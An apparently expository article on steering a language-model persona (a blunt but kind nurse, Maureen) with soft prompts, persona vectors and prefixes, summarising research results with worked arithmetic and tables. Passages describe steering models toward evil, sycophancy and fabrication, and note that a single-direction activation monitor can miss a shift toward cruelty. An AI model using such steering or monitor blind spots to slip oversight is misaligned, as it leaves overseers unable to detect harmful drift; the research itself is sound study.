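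Translating a soft prompt into words also loses a lot. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) describes a model trained to do this, and the prompts it wrote kept 32% of the original performance on average. A character may have habits that are hard to put into words, such as how long Maureen waits before she says something kind. FATE-5 doesn't show whether soft prompts capture such habits, because its five scores are easy to write down.

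A soft prompt is also short. In *PERSOMA* (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024), a user's history of 50 films took about 16,000 tokens as text and 130 as a learned soft prompt. Five hundred of Maureen's exchanges would likewise fit into twenty positions.

Real people leave posts and survey answers to train on, but Maureen is invented, so someone has to write those exchanges first. If a developer has another model write her replies from a description, the soft prompt will copy whatever that model made up to fill gaps in the description. A patient writer could produce the few hundred exchanges that Kasahara and colleagues used, but would also have to include conversations with people who argue, joke and change the subject.

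Training a soft prompt also requires access to the model's weights, because backpropagation has to pass through every layer. Using one requires a way to insert vectors after the embedding lookup, and most commercial interfaces accept only text. In practice, people can use soft prompts only with open-weight models, unless they work for the company that owns the model.

Finally, the outcome depends on the scorer. A program can check a mathematical answer, but not whether a reply fits Maureen's character. The second stage of FATE-5 shows how a reasonable-looking score can go wrong. When Cho and colleagues dropped the term for matching the traits and rewarded the model only for naturalness, naturalness itself fell from 43.0 to 19.4. The judge could give only five scores, so most sets of candidates ended in a tie, and only 37 of the 200 profiles produced a pair to learn from. The model trained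 on those pairs wrote replies of about 12 tokens, a third of their previous length.

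## Persona vectors and other activation directions

Making a persona vector for one of Maureen's traits requires only a description of the trait, because the model writes the examples itself. It also requires no training, unlike a soft prompt, which is trained on hundreds of her replies.

The idea that a direction can represent a meaning is older than chatbots. In word2vec, an early system for turning words into vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came close to "queen". Lambert traces persona vectors back to this finding.

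### From a description to a vector

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that later papers have mostly adopted. Here is how it would work for a trait such as bluntness.

1. The developer writes a short description of bluntness and gives it to a strong language model. That model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair telling a model to be blunt and the other telling it not to be. It also writes forty questions that give a speaker the chance to be blunt, and a scoring guide.
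2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half are for testing the finished vector.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for bluntness.
4. At a chosen layer, software averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer, which gives one vector per answer.
5. The software averages these vectors over the blunt answers and over the others, and subtracts the second average from the first.

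If h⁺ stands for the vectors from the blunt answers and h⁻ for the rest, the persona vector is

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

As before, steering an activation *h* with a coefficient α gives

h′ = h + αv

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the blunt answers average (3, 1) and the others (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0). If the model is about to answer the man with the infected hand and its activation is (0.5, 2), adding v with a coefficient of 1.5 gives (0.5 + 1.5 × 2, 2 + 1.5 × 0) = (3.5, 2). The first number is now above the blunt average of 3, and the second hasn't changed.

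Both groups of answers respond to the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels in the subtraction. The vector still includes any unintended average difference between the groups. Blunt answers tend to be short, for example, so a vector for bluntness will also partly represent brevity.

### Layer, tokens and coefficient

A vector's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is added. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made ten personality vectors for Qwen2.5 7B and added each at five layers with a coefficient of 1. The average trait score was 50.5 at layer 5, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. The carelessness vector gave a score of 84.4 at layer 20 and at most 17.5 at the other four layers. The best layer also depends on the model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that it was most often layer 20 in Qwen3 8B and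 layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate method in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. They look for the layer where a tiny push changes the next-word probabilities most, once for each trait on neutral prompts and again for each new prompt. They then steer at both layers, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. This separated high from low levels of a trait more widely than steering at either layer alone.

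The usual procedure averages activations over the whole answer because a trait such as bluntness rarely shows in a single word. Bhandari and colleagues instead used only the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the entire text. They also started from thousands of dialogues already labelled as high or low in a trait, so their vectors depend on those labels rather than on how a model interprets a description.

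In the example, a coefficient of 1 moves the average tactful activation, (1, 1), to the average blunt one, (3, 1). A coefficient of 2.5, the highest that Zeng and colleagues used, moves it far beyond the activations typical of the model when told to be blunt. In Lambert's description of a vector for evil, the model's advice gets slightly less ethical at 0.5, the model suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. He also mentions research in which raising the coefficient further eventually weakened the trait.

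Coefficients from different papers aren't comparable, because the papers don't all scale their directions the same way. Bhandari and colleagues scale every direction to length 1 and then use coefficients between 4 and 12. They chose the highest coefficient that kept fluency at 3.5 or better on a five-point scale, though several of the average fluency scores they report are slightly lower. Finding a good layer and coefficient takes time. Zeng and colleagues spent nearly ten hours on a high-end graphics processor trying five layers with six coefficients for one trait.

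### Measuring a trait with the same vector

A persona vector can also measure a trait without changing anything. The projection of an activation onto the vector is

p = (h · v) / |v|

where h · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the vector's length. For the activation (0.5, 2) this gives (0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 2 = 0.5, which is lower than the tactful average of 1. After steering, the projection is 3.5.

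Chen and colleagues measured the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. According to Lambert, this measurement predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait, so a developer could stop Maureen from sending a fawning answer before its first word. Chen and colleagues also used projections to find training examples likely to shift a model's personality. Researchers similarly use the assistant axis to detect drift.

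A projection measures an activation along only one direction. The activations (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −7) have the same projection onto (2, 0). If the second number tracked kindness, a monitor for bluntness would not detect Maureen turning cruel.

### What the vector takes from the description

As a word in a prompt, "blunt" could describe a kind nurse or a cruel one, and turning the word into a vector doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the second number in the example tracks kindness, the blunt average of (3, 1) could come from answers that were all moderately kind, or from an even mix of very kind answers at (3, 3) and cruel ones at (3, −1). The vector is (2, 0) in both cases.

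But suppose the target model gives nasty answers when instructed to be blunt, and all those answers lie near (3, −1). The vector is then (2, −2), and the same coefficient of 1.5 moves the activation (0.5, 2) to (3.5, −1). This adds the bluntness the developer wanted but also removes the kindness.

Published trait descriptions often bundle qualities in this way. Zeng and colleagues have no separate trait for bluntness, but include it in their description of "impolite", which begins "Bluntness, irritation, or social disregard over tact and warmth", and in the low end of "gentle". Feng and colleagues list being direct under "self-interested", alongside being competitive and putting personal goals first. Using any of these ready-made vectors for Maureen would make her colder than intended.

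The contrasting prompts used to turn a description into a vector also affect the result. Feng and colleagues had different models write these prompts and tested the resulting vectors in Llama 3 8B. The vectors scored 9.60 out of 10 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts and 8.93 when a very small Qwen model did. A model given a written description interprets a word like "blunt" afresh in each conversation, whereas a vector applies the same interpretation every time, averaged from the model's answers to a few dozen questions.

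### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues tested which traits a vector can change by making vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits came from four domains: the manner of a clinician, general personality and style, the manner of a primary-school teacher, and the conduct of an AI agent carrying out tasks. For each trait they measured the baseline (the average score without steering) and the gain (how much the score rose at a coefficient of 2.5, averaged over the layers they tried). They then sorted the traits by the following rules.

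- A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain at most 10.
- It is steerable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain at least 10.
- It is intractable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain at most 10, or if the model won't write examples of it.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3 8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
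| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

One general trait is missing for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write examples of evil behaviour.

Steering increased exaggerated and unwelcome styles the most. In Qwen3 8B, hyperbole rose by 42 points, impoliteness by 41 and making things up by 39. Traits that developers train for hardly changed. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the desirable traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, but none of the undesirable ones were. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out departures from a model's defaults, and that a map describes the situation better than a set of sliders.

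Part of this pattern follows from the scale. A trait with a baseline of 92 can gain at most 8 points, so it counts as natural however powerful its vector is. The baseline alone predicted the label for 49 of the 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Natural traits can still have effective vectors, as subtracting them shows. When Feng and colleagues subtracted the calmness vector in Qwen2.5 7B, using a coefficient of −1, the calmness score fell from 96.1 to 54.8. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative coefficients.

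The ceiling can't explain every result. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the vector for humour lowered the humour score by 27 points, and adding the one for empathy lowered empathy by 8. The vectors may have been added too strongly. The study didn't test a random vector of the same length as a control, which matters because any large disturbance might make a model invent facts. The study also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so that model scored its own answers. The labels are also coarse, and moving the threshold for the gain to 5 or 15 changed up to ten of them per model.

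For Maureen, the results suggest that adding a bluntness vector would change the models' behavior a lot and adding a kindness vector would change it very little, because these models are already kind without being asked.

### Two vectors at once

Maureen has to be blunt and kind in the same sentence, so the effect of adding two vectors together matters. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3 8B, at layer 20 and with a coefficient of 2.5 for each vector. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its highest score when its vector was used alone. A pair was constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. It was dominant if one trait stayed above 50 while the other lost more than 20 points, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

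| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

The destructive pairs included some that one would expect to get on well, such as angry with evil and evil with sarcastic. Their vectors were also more alike than those of the constructive pairs, with an average cosine of 0.24 against 0.13. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.)

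For angry and evil, too much steering is a more plausible explanation than a conflict between the traits, which is unlikely. The sum of two equally long vectors at right angles is about 1.4 times as long as either one, and the closer their directions, the longer the sum. Each vector was already at the highest coefficient in the study, so combining them may have pushed the model past the point where more steering weakens the trait. Repeating the experiment with smaller coefficients would show whether this is right.

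If kindness is natural and bluntness steerable, Maureen's case falls in the middle row of the table. Both traits were present in 26 of that row's 48 pairs. In the other 22, the steerable trait was missing, which would leave Maureen with an assistant as kind as before but not especially blunt.

### Adding and scaling the Big Five

Feng and colleagues are more optimistic about combining vectors. They made a vector for each end of each Big Five trait, so extraversion has an outgoing vector and a solitary one. These are some of the scores in Qwen2.5 7B, with the coefficient at the top.

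| Vector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The scores always rise here, but by very different amounts for different traits. A coefficient of 1 makes the model thoroughly careless, moderately nervous and barely self-interested, so "blunt 1.5, kind 1.0" doesn't mean that a character is 50% more blunt than kind. Feng and colleagues attribute the low scores for self-interest to safety training. On a different test, steering Llama 3 8B towards the same end of the scale produced a score of 4.75 out of 5.

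To test combinations of vectors, they turned the items of a personality questionnaire into situations, such as the night before a job interview, and had a judge rate the steered model's responses from 1 to 5. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors produced high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Adding two vectors doesn't always raise both traits equally. Lambert reports from the same paper that inventive plus outgoing raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20.

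The vectors also affect traits that nobody meant to change. When the researchers added only the nervous vector, with a coefficient of 2, the nervousness score rose by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. In the one combination they checked, the side effects of two vectors added up exactly. With a coefficient of 1, the inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector alone by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4 points, from 2.8 to 11.2. In another test, the researchers held the outgoing vector's coefficient constant and raised the compassionate vector's from −1 to 2, and extraversion changed by only about two points.

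These are favourable cases. The paper calls its ten vectors "approximately orthogonal", meaning nearly at right angles, but its figures include a cosine of 0.75 between calm and dependable and 0.64 between outgoing and careless. It suggests that the model has picked up stereotypes from its training text, in which calm people are reliable and sociable people are careless. It does not measure spill-over for either pair. A developer who wants Maureen to be calm in a crisis but hopeless with paperwork would be working against the overlap between calm and dependable.

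Bhandari and colleagues found even more overlap among their vectors for the Big Five traits. In each of four models, three independent directions accounted for 93% to 96% of the differences among the five vectors, and one direction alone accounted for at least half. If the vectors were of equal length and at right angles to one another, three directions would account for at most 75%. The researchers use this shared structure to filter out noise, but it also means that adjusting the five vectors controls fewer than five separate things.

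### Is a sum of traits a character?

Any set of coefficients gives a function from situations to responses, so in the broad sense it selects a character. Selecting a specific character, such as Maureen, is harder. If a developer sets the ten Big Five coefficients to match her temperament and then asks the model where she trained, the vectors provide no information about the answer, since a lorry driver or a judge could have the same ten coefficients.

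Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the biography in a written profile. One of their test characters, Marcus Johnson, owns a food truck and is having a terrible day when someone invites him to join a traders' association. Without steering, the model thanks the association politely and explains that it needs to manage its time better. With steering, it says "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains that the generator is breaking down. The steered reply is more convincing, but the vectors only changed how flustered Marcus sounds, while his name, trade and troubles came from the profile.

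It is unclear whether a vector could hold a character's biography. A role average like those of Lu and colleagues might make the model talk about wards, but it would produce a generic nurse rather than Maureen. The developer could instead extract a vector from Maureen's own replies, but averaging would dilute the details. If 200 replies contain 20,000 tokens and her late husband's name accounts for five of them, those five make up 0.025% of the average. The software then adds the same vector at every token, whether the question is about her husband or about antibiotics. Later layers might in principle use the information about him only when someone asks, but none of these experiments tested that.

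Maureen's loyalties are a different problem because, unlike a trait, a loyalty has an object as well as an amount. Turning up compassion doesn't determine how she treats the friend and former colleague who stole morphine for a dying husband, because she could feel it for the friend or for the patients who went without. Turning up dependability doesn't either, since she could be dependable to the hospital or to the friend. If the vectors don't supply the object, the model has to, and the easiest choice is whoever is talking. Maureen would then promise the friend to keep quiet in one conversation and promise the hospital to speak up in the next, with the same coefficients in both.

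Fixed coefficients also apply the same push in every situation, whereas Maureen is curt with the man who wants to wait till Monday and gentler with the daughter who blames herself for her mother's stroke. The model may soften the second reply by itself, since steering only shifts an activation that already depends on the question. Feng and colleagues evidently thought this wasn't enough. In their full system, the model reads the character's profile and the latest message, then chooses new coefficients between −2 and 2 for every turn. Over 800 test scenes with Qwen2.5 7B, a judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one 83.4% of the time. This fell to 75.2% when the coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, so the exact amounts matter. The model still relies on the written profile and the scene to work out when Marcus should be flustered.

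A similar approach would make sense for Maureen, with her history and loyalties in the prompt and a vector to adjust her bluntness. But a prompt about a blunt nurse already changes the activations before the vector is added. If the prompt has moved the first number from 0.5 to 2.5, adding 1.5 times (2, 0) raises it to 5.5, nearly twice the blunt average. A coefficient that suited the default assistant would therefore be too large for Maureen, and the developer would have to tune it again after every substantial change to the prompt.

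## Whether one medium can reproduce another

A description and a persona vector can both shift the same activation towards bluntness, so the media might all be able to specify the same characters. A developer could then translate a character such as Maureen from one medium into another. If the media can't all do this, a vector may produce characters that no description can, or the reverse.

A specification *z′* in one medium exactly reproduces *z* in another if c_z′(*s*) = c_z(*s*) in every situation *s*. It approximately reproduces *z* if the two distributions of replies differ little in the situations that matter. Much of the research compares activations instead. This is a stricter test, because identical activations lead to identical replies, but different activations in the middle of a model can still lead to the same replies.

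### From words to soft prompts to prefixes

Translating words into a soft prompt is trivial. The model already turns the 40 or so tokens of Maureen's description into 40 vectors, so a developer can save those vectors, insert them as a soft prompt and get the same replies.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a soft prompt can in turn be converted into a prefix, the method in which an optimiser sets the keys and values at every layer. Positions in a chat model cannot attend to later ones, so nothing the user writes afterwards can affect the keys and values at the soft prompt's positions. A developer can compute them once, store them as a prefix, and get the same activations for the rest of the conversation. The proof fails for models of two or more layers in which positions can also attend to later ones.

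The reverse translations are not always possible. A prefix contains many more numbers than a soft prompt of the same length, so most prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt of that length. Li and Liang accordingly ranked prefixes as the most expressive of the three, followed by soft prompts and then text.

Even prefixes have a limit, which Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, identified. Suppose an attention head (one of several units in a layer that each do their own matching of queries and keys) gives "red" 60% of its attention and "Monday" 40%. A prefix that attracts half the attention reduces these to 30% and 20%, but the ratio is still three to two. If π is the prefix's share, the head's new output is

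(1 − π) × old output + π × average of the prefix's values

So a prefix can reduce how much the message contributes to the attention head's output and add a contribution of its own, but it can't make the head give "Monday" more weight than "red". Petrov and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn tasks that need new attention patterns through a prefix, and that prefixes are strictly less expressive than retraining.

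The ratio is fixed only for given inputs to a layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, so it can change the queries and keys in the second. In experiments for *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), prefixes altered attention patterns considerably, and longer ones altered them more. Petrov, Torr and Bibi also followed their original paper with one that has a more optimistic title, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024).

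A persona vector doesn't have this limit. Adding it to an activation changes the query that the next layer computes, and the new query may match "Monday" better than "red". It isn't known whether any of Maureen's traits depend on such a change.

### Trading examples for steering

Bigelow and colleagues, whose discount for later examples came up earlier, offer the most complete account of examples and steering as two routes to the same result. They treat examples as evidence about which character is speaking and steering as a change in the prior. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add:

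log-odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

*b* is the log of the prior odds, *m* is the steering coefficient and *N* is the number of examples. The constant *a* sets how much each unit of steering counts, γ sets how much the examples count, and α sets how quickly each further example adds less.

With invented constants (b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5), the formula gives these results.

| Steering coefficient | Chance of the persona's answer after 4 examples | Examples needed for even odds |
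|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 28 |
| 0 | 5% | 16 |
| 1 | 27% | 7 |
| 2 | 73% | 2 |

The first unit of steering reduces the number of examples needed by nine, and the second by about five. The formula also predicts sudden changes. A given step in the log-odds changes a probability a lot near one half but barely near 0 or 1, so when a model is close to the crossover point, a little more steering or a few more examples can switch its behaviour.

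Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples and then asked whether a statement was something it would say. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the rest, so a model couldn't match it by always agreeing. They fitted each persona's constants using some steering coefficients and predicted the results for others. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. Many of these probabilities lie near 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to get, but the predicted and actual crossover points also correlated at 0.97. Results for the full range of conditions were about as good in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. For traits the model already showed, such as openness, the correlation was 0.87.

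The formula fails when steering is strong. The model's answers then approach a fifty-fifty split between "yes" and "no", even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini.

Examples and steering can be interchangeable for one trait without being interchangeable for a whole character. The experiment measured each persona only by the probability of one answer, so any two methods that raise that probability equally can substitute for each other. In the example of the two blunt nurses, a pure bluntness vector would raise the odds of both equally, just as blunt replies do. It could replace those replies, but not the exchange about the mother's stroke. Replacing that exchange would take a second vector, for kindness, and the formula covers only one persona and its opposite.

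### One activation in place of a prompt token

Bigelow and colleagues compared answers. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) looked inside the model and asked whether changing the activation of a token already in the text could have the same effect on an attention head as adding another token to the prompt.

A head's output is a weighted average of the values at earlier positions. Suppose the last token of the man's question has weight 1 and value 4, and all the other tokens together have weight 6 and value 0. (Real values have many numbers, and one is enough here.) Adding a prompt token with weight 3 and value 8 makes the output

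(1 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 6 × 0) / (1 + 3 + 6) = 2.8

Without the prompt token, steering can still produce a weighted average of 2.8 by raising the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 7, since (4 × 7 + 6 × 0) / (4 + 6) = 2.8.

Steering has to set the weight and the value separately. The theorem therefore requires a direction *z* that changes how much attention the token receives but not what it contributes:

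W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0

where *q* is the query, and the matrices W_K and W_V turn an activation into a key and a value. This should usually be easy to satisfy. If activations have 4,096 numbers and a head's values have 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged.

If the condition holds, the theorem guarantees that some change to the activation gives an exact match, but only for one head at one layer with all other activations fixed. A real prompt token affects every layer and every later position. The change also depends on the query, which will be different for the next token of Maureen's reply. The match still holds if the new query differs from the old one only in directions that don't affect its attention scores with the relevant keys. For one prompt token and one steered token with keys of 128 numbers, there are 126 or 127 independent directions of this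 kind. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the new query's distance from the set of queries that match.

More tokens make the match harder to keep, because each can add a direction in which the query must not move. With 40 prompt tokens, about the length of Maureen's description, as few as 87 of the 128 directions may be left, and with 127 tokens there may be none. In tests on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the error grew with distance, as predicted, and tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens.

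These constructed changes differ from persona vectors, which don't depend on the prompt or the query. However, Zhu and Zhu found that the constructed changes correlate highly with directions computed as a difference of averages. The result also led them to a method they call prefix steering, which is unrelated to the trained prefixes above. Because a prompt acts only through the start of the context, they applied ordinary steering vectors only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next few.

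The experiments covered four models and five tasks: safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It even affected the format of final answers that followed a long stretch of reasoning. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused the request without further steering.

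The refusal may have continued because the altered activation was still in the context, or because the word "Sorry" was. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't distinguish the two. If the word was the cause, the vector in effect produced a one-word example, and the model continued from it as it would from any text.

### Prompts push some tokens harder than others

A persona vector usually adds the same amount to the activations at every token of the reply. To measure what a prompt adds, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took replies that a model had written under a prompt, ran the same words through the model without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

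For a prompt to be equivalent to a constant vector, these differences would have to point in the same direction and be equally large at every token. But a prompt instructing Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic changed its activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, and results were similar for other traits and models. In Maureen's case, a prompt might act strongly where she chooses between "No" and "Well" and hardly at all on the second half of "antibiotics", while a constant vector would push equally hard at both points.

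Heyman and Vandeputte built a replacement for the prompt that decides at each token how hard to push:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training chooses the direction *v*, the weights *w* and the number *b* to make the new activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces. If w · h + b is 2 at "No" and −0.4 at the next token, the software adds 2α times the direction at "No" and nothing at the next token.

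The researchers tested the method on three traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. A judge model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, and they adjusted the steering strength until the replies were as coherent as those produced with a prompt. The table gives average trait scores out of 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
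| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The replacement matched or beat the prompt when it acted at every layer. But constant vectors did nearly as well there, so varying the steering from token to token helped mainly when only one layer was steered. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest this is because constant vectors at every layer brought the later activations fairly close to those under the prompt, as if the model had redistributed the steering.

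The researchers also compared five differently worded prompts for the same trait. From layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onwards, the intervention's activations were closer to those of the prompt it imitated than the other prompts' activations were. Rewording "be sycophantic" therefore changes the model's internal state more than replacing the prompt with a well-trained intervention does.

The method did worse on format instructions. For several kinds, training hardly reduced the difference from the prompt's activations, which suggests that a single direction per layer can't represent them. Others take an argument, such as the number in "answer in three sections", which the setup has no way to include. Maureen's loyalties also need an object, so a replacement trained on "loyalty" would probably have the same problem.

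### Steered activations that no prompt produces

The replacement comes close to a prompt's activations but doesn't match them exactly. In the other direction, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt exactly reproduces a steered model's activations.

The proof works by counting. Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list them all, and each produces one activation at a given position and layer. These activations are separate points in a continuous space. A random point in that space has no chance of matching any of them exactly, just as a random point on a ruler has no chance of landing exactly on a mark with no width.

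A developer computes a persona vector from the model itself, so Mishra and colleagues treat the model's weights, rather than the vector, as random. For a steered activation to equal a prompt's activation, the weights must satisfy an exact equation. Because the model is a smooth function of its weights, and some weights break the equation, only a vanishingly small share of possible weights can satisfy it. Mishra and colleagues also show that if someone designs a vector to match the activations at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

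They then searched for matching prompts in three small models. At each position, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one whose activation matched. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with an evil persona vector it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original question back. They recovered a question about getting ahead in a career word for word, and the model answered it with ordinary advice. The search considered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it could not have found a description placed before the question.

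### Do different activations mean different behaviour?

Mishra and colleagues go further and write that no real prompt exhibits the steered model's behaviour. The proof doesn't support this, because it applies equally to adding one millionth of the evil vector. That would also produce activations that match no prompt, but the replies would be practically unchanged.

The proof by Mishra and colleagues builds on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues, that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations. By this standard of exact matching, even "You are blunt" and "You're blunt" fail to match, though nobody would say that they select different characters. The more important question is how closely a prompt can match, which Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, but a test with a heavily rounded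 model gave similar results.

Distance between activations is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the search, the prompt whose activations were closest to the evil ones was the plain question, which produced none of the evil behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B examples of a behaviour that a steering vector also produced. With enough examples, the model showed the behaviour more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The researchers cite this as evidence that examples and steering are not equivalent. It is evidence against a shared mechanism, but it is compatible with the account of Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how often a behaviour occurs.

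Only a result about outputs can show that a medium can't reproduce a behaviour. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for some sets of questions, text prompts of limited length can't make any model with fixed weights give every possible set of answers within a given error. Counting shows how such a limit can arise. A thousand yes/no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 10³⁰¹, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens. If the model always gives its most probable answer, these prompts can produce at most one in 10⁵¹ of the possible sets. By contrast, Yu and colleagues note, earlier work had shown that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset.

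However, nearly all of those sets of answers are random noise and don't form a character. A person's answers are consistent with one another, and the model learned from text by and about people, so words are much more likely to be able to specify the sets a developer would want. The mathematics experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a soft prompt did far better than written instructions, is a better reason to expect some differences in practice, though it tested a skill rather than a character.

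A model's training may also limit several media at once. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat the best possible prompt as evidence given to a Bayesian predictor, and infer that some targets can be reached only by changing the weights. In the simplest case, a character with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Steering may not help either, since Bigelow and colleagues suggest that no amount of it will make a model believe in a concept it doesn't represent.

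### Proof, measurement and conjecture

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some soft prompt exactly reproduces any text prompt | Proved, by copying the embeddings |
| Some prefix exactly reproduces any soft prompt | Proved for models that attend only to earlier positions |
| A change to one activation can replace an added prompt token | Proved for one attention head, with everything else fixed |
| Steering and examples trade off by a simple formula | Measured on yes/no answers about single traits, with moderate steering |
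| A trained intervention can replace a prompt for a trait | Measured for three traits in three models |
| Some description gives nearly the same behaviour as a given persona vector | Conjecture |
| All four media can select the same complete character | Conjecture |

The last two claims could be tested with Maureen. A developer would steer a model with her blunt and kind vectors, collect its replies, and have a program search for the description that makes those replies most probable. The developer would then compare the steered model with the described one in new situations, including arguments and talk about roses. The two would certainly differ somewhat, so the developer would also need to measure how much Maureen changes when her description is reworded. If replacing the vectors with the best description changed her no more than rewording does, the choice between them would make no practical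 difference to her character in those situations.

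## How closely each medium hits its target

Even if some description and some pair of vectors would produce the same Maureen, a developer has to find them in a limited number of tries. The practical question is how close people have come with each medium.

A specification can miss its target in four ways. Suppose a developer scores replies from 0 to 100 for bluntness and kindness. The default assistant scores 20 for bluntness and 85 for kindness, and the developer wants a character called Maureen to score 70 and 85.

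| Result | Bluntness | Kindness | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 95 | The wrong trait changed |
| B | 95 | 85 | The right trait changed too much |
| C | 70 | 40 | Something else changed as well |
| D | 70 | 85 | Both scores are right, but she talks like a lorry driver |

A judge who scores only how blunt the replies are would rank B first and see nothing wrong with C or D. Most published comparisons check one or two of these four things, so a medium that does best in one comparison may do badly in another.

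### The right trait

In the broadest comparison, *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used prompts, steering and retraining to make four models express emotions such as anger, joy and guilt. They borrowed their tests from psychology. The model described how it felt, recalled an invented memory, or continued an ambiguous scene, such as a late-night text message from an unknown number. GPT-4o then labelled each answer with one of eight emotions or "neutral". In a separate test, the steered model picked its own emotion from a list. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

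| Method | Free text shows the right emotion | Picks the right emotion from a list | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Instruction with five statements | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers, coefficient 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Vector at every layer, coefficient 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector at every layer, coefficient 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
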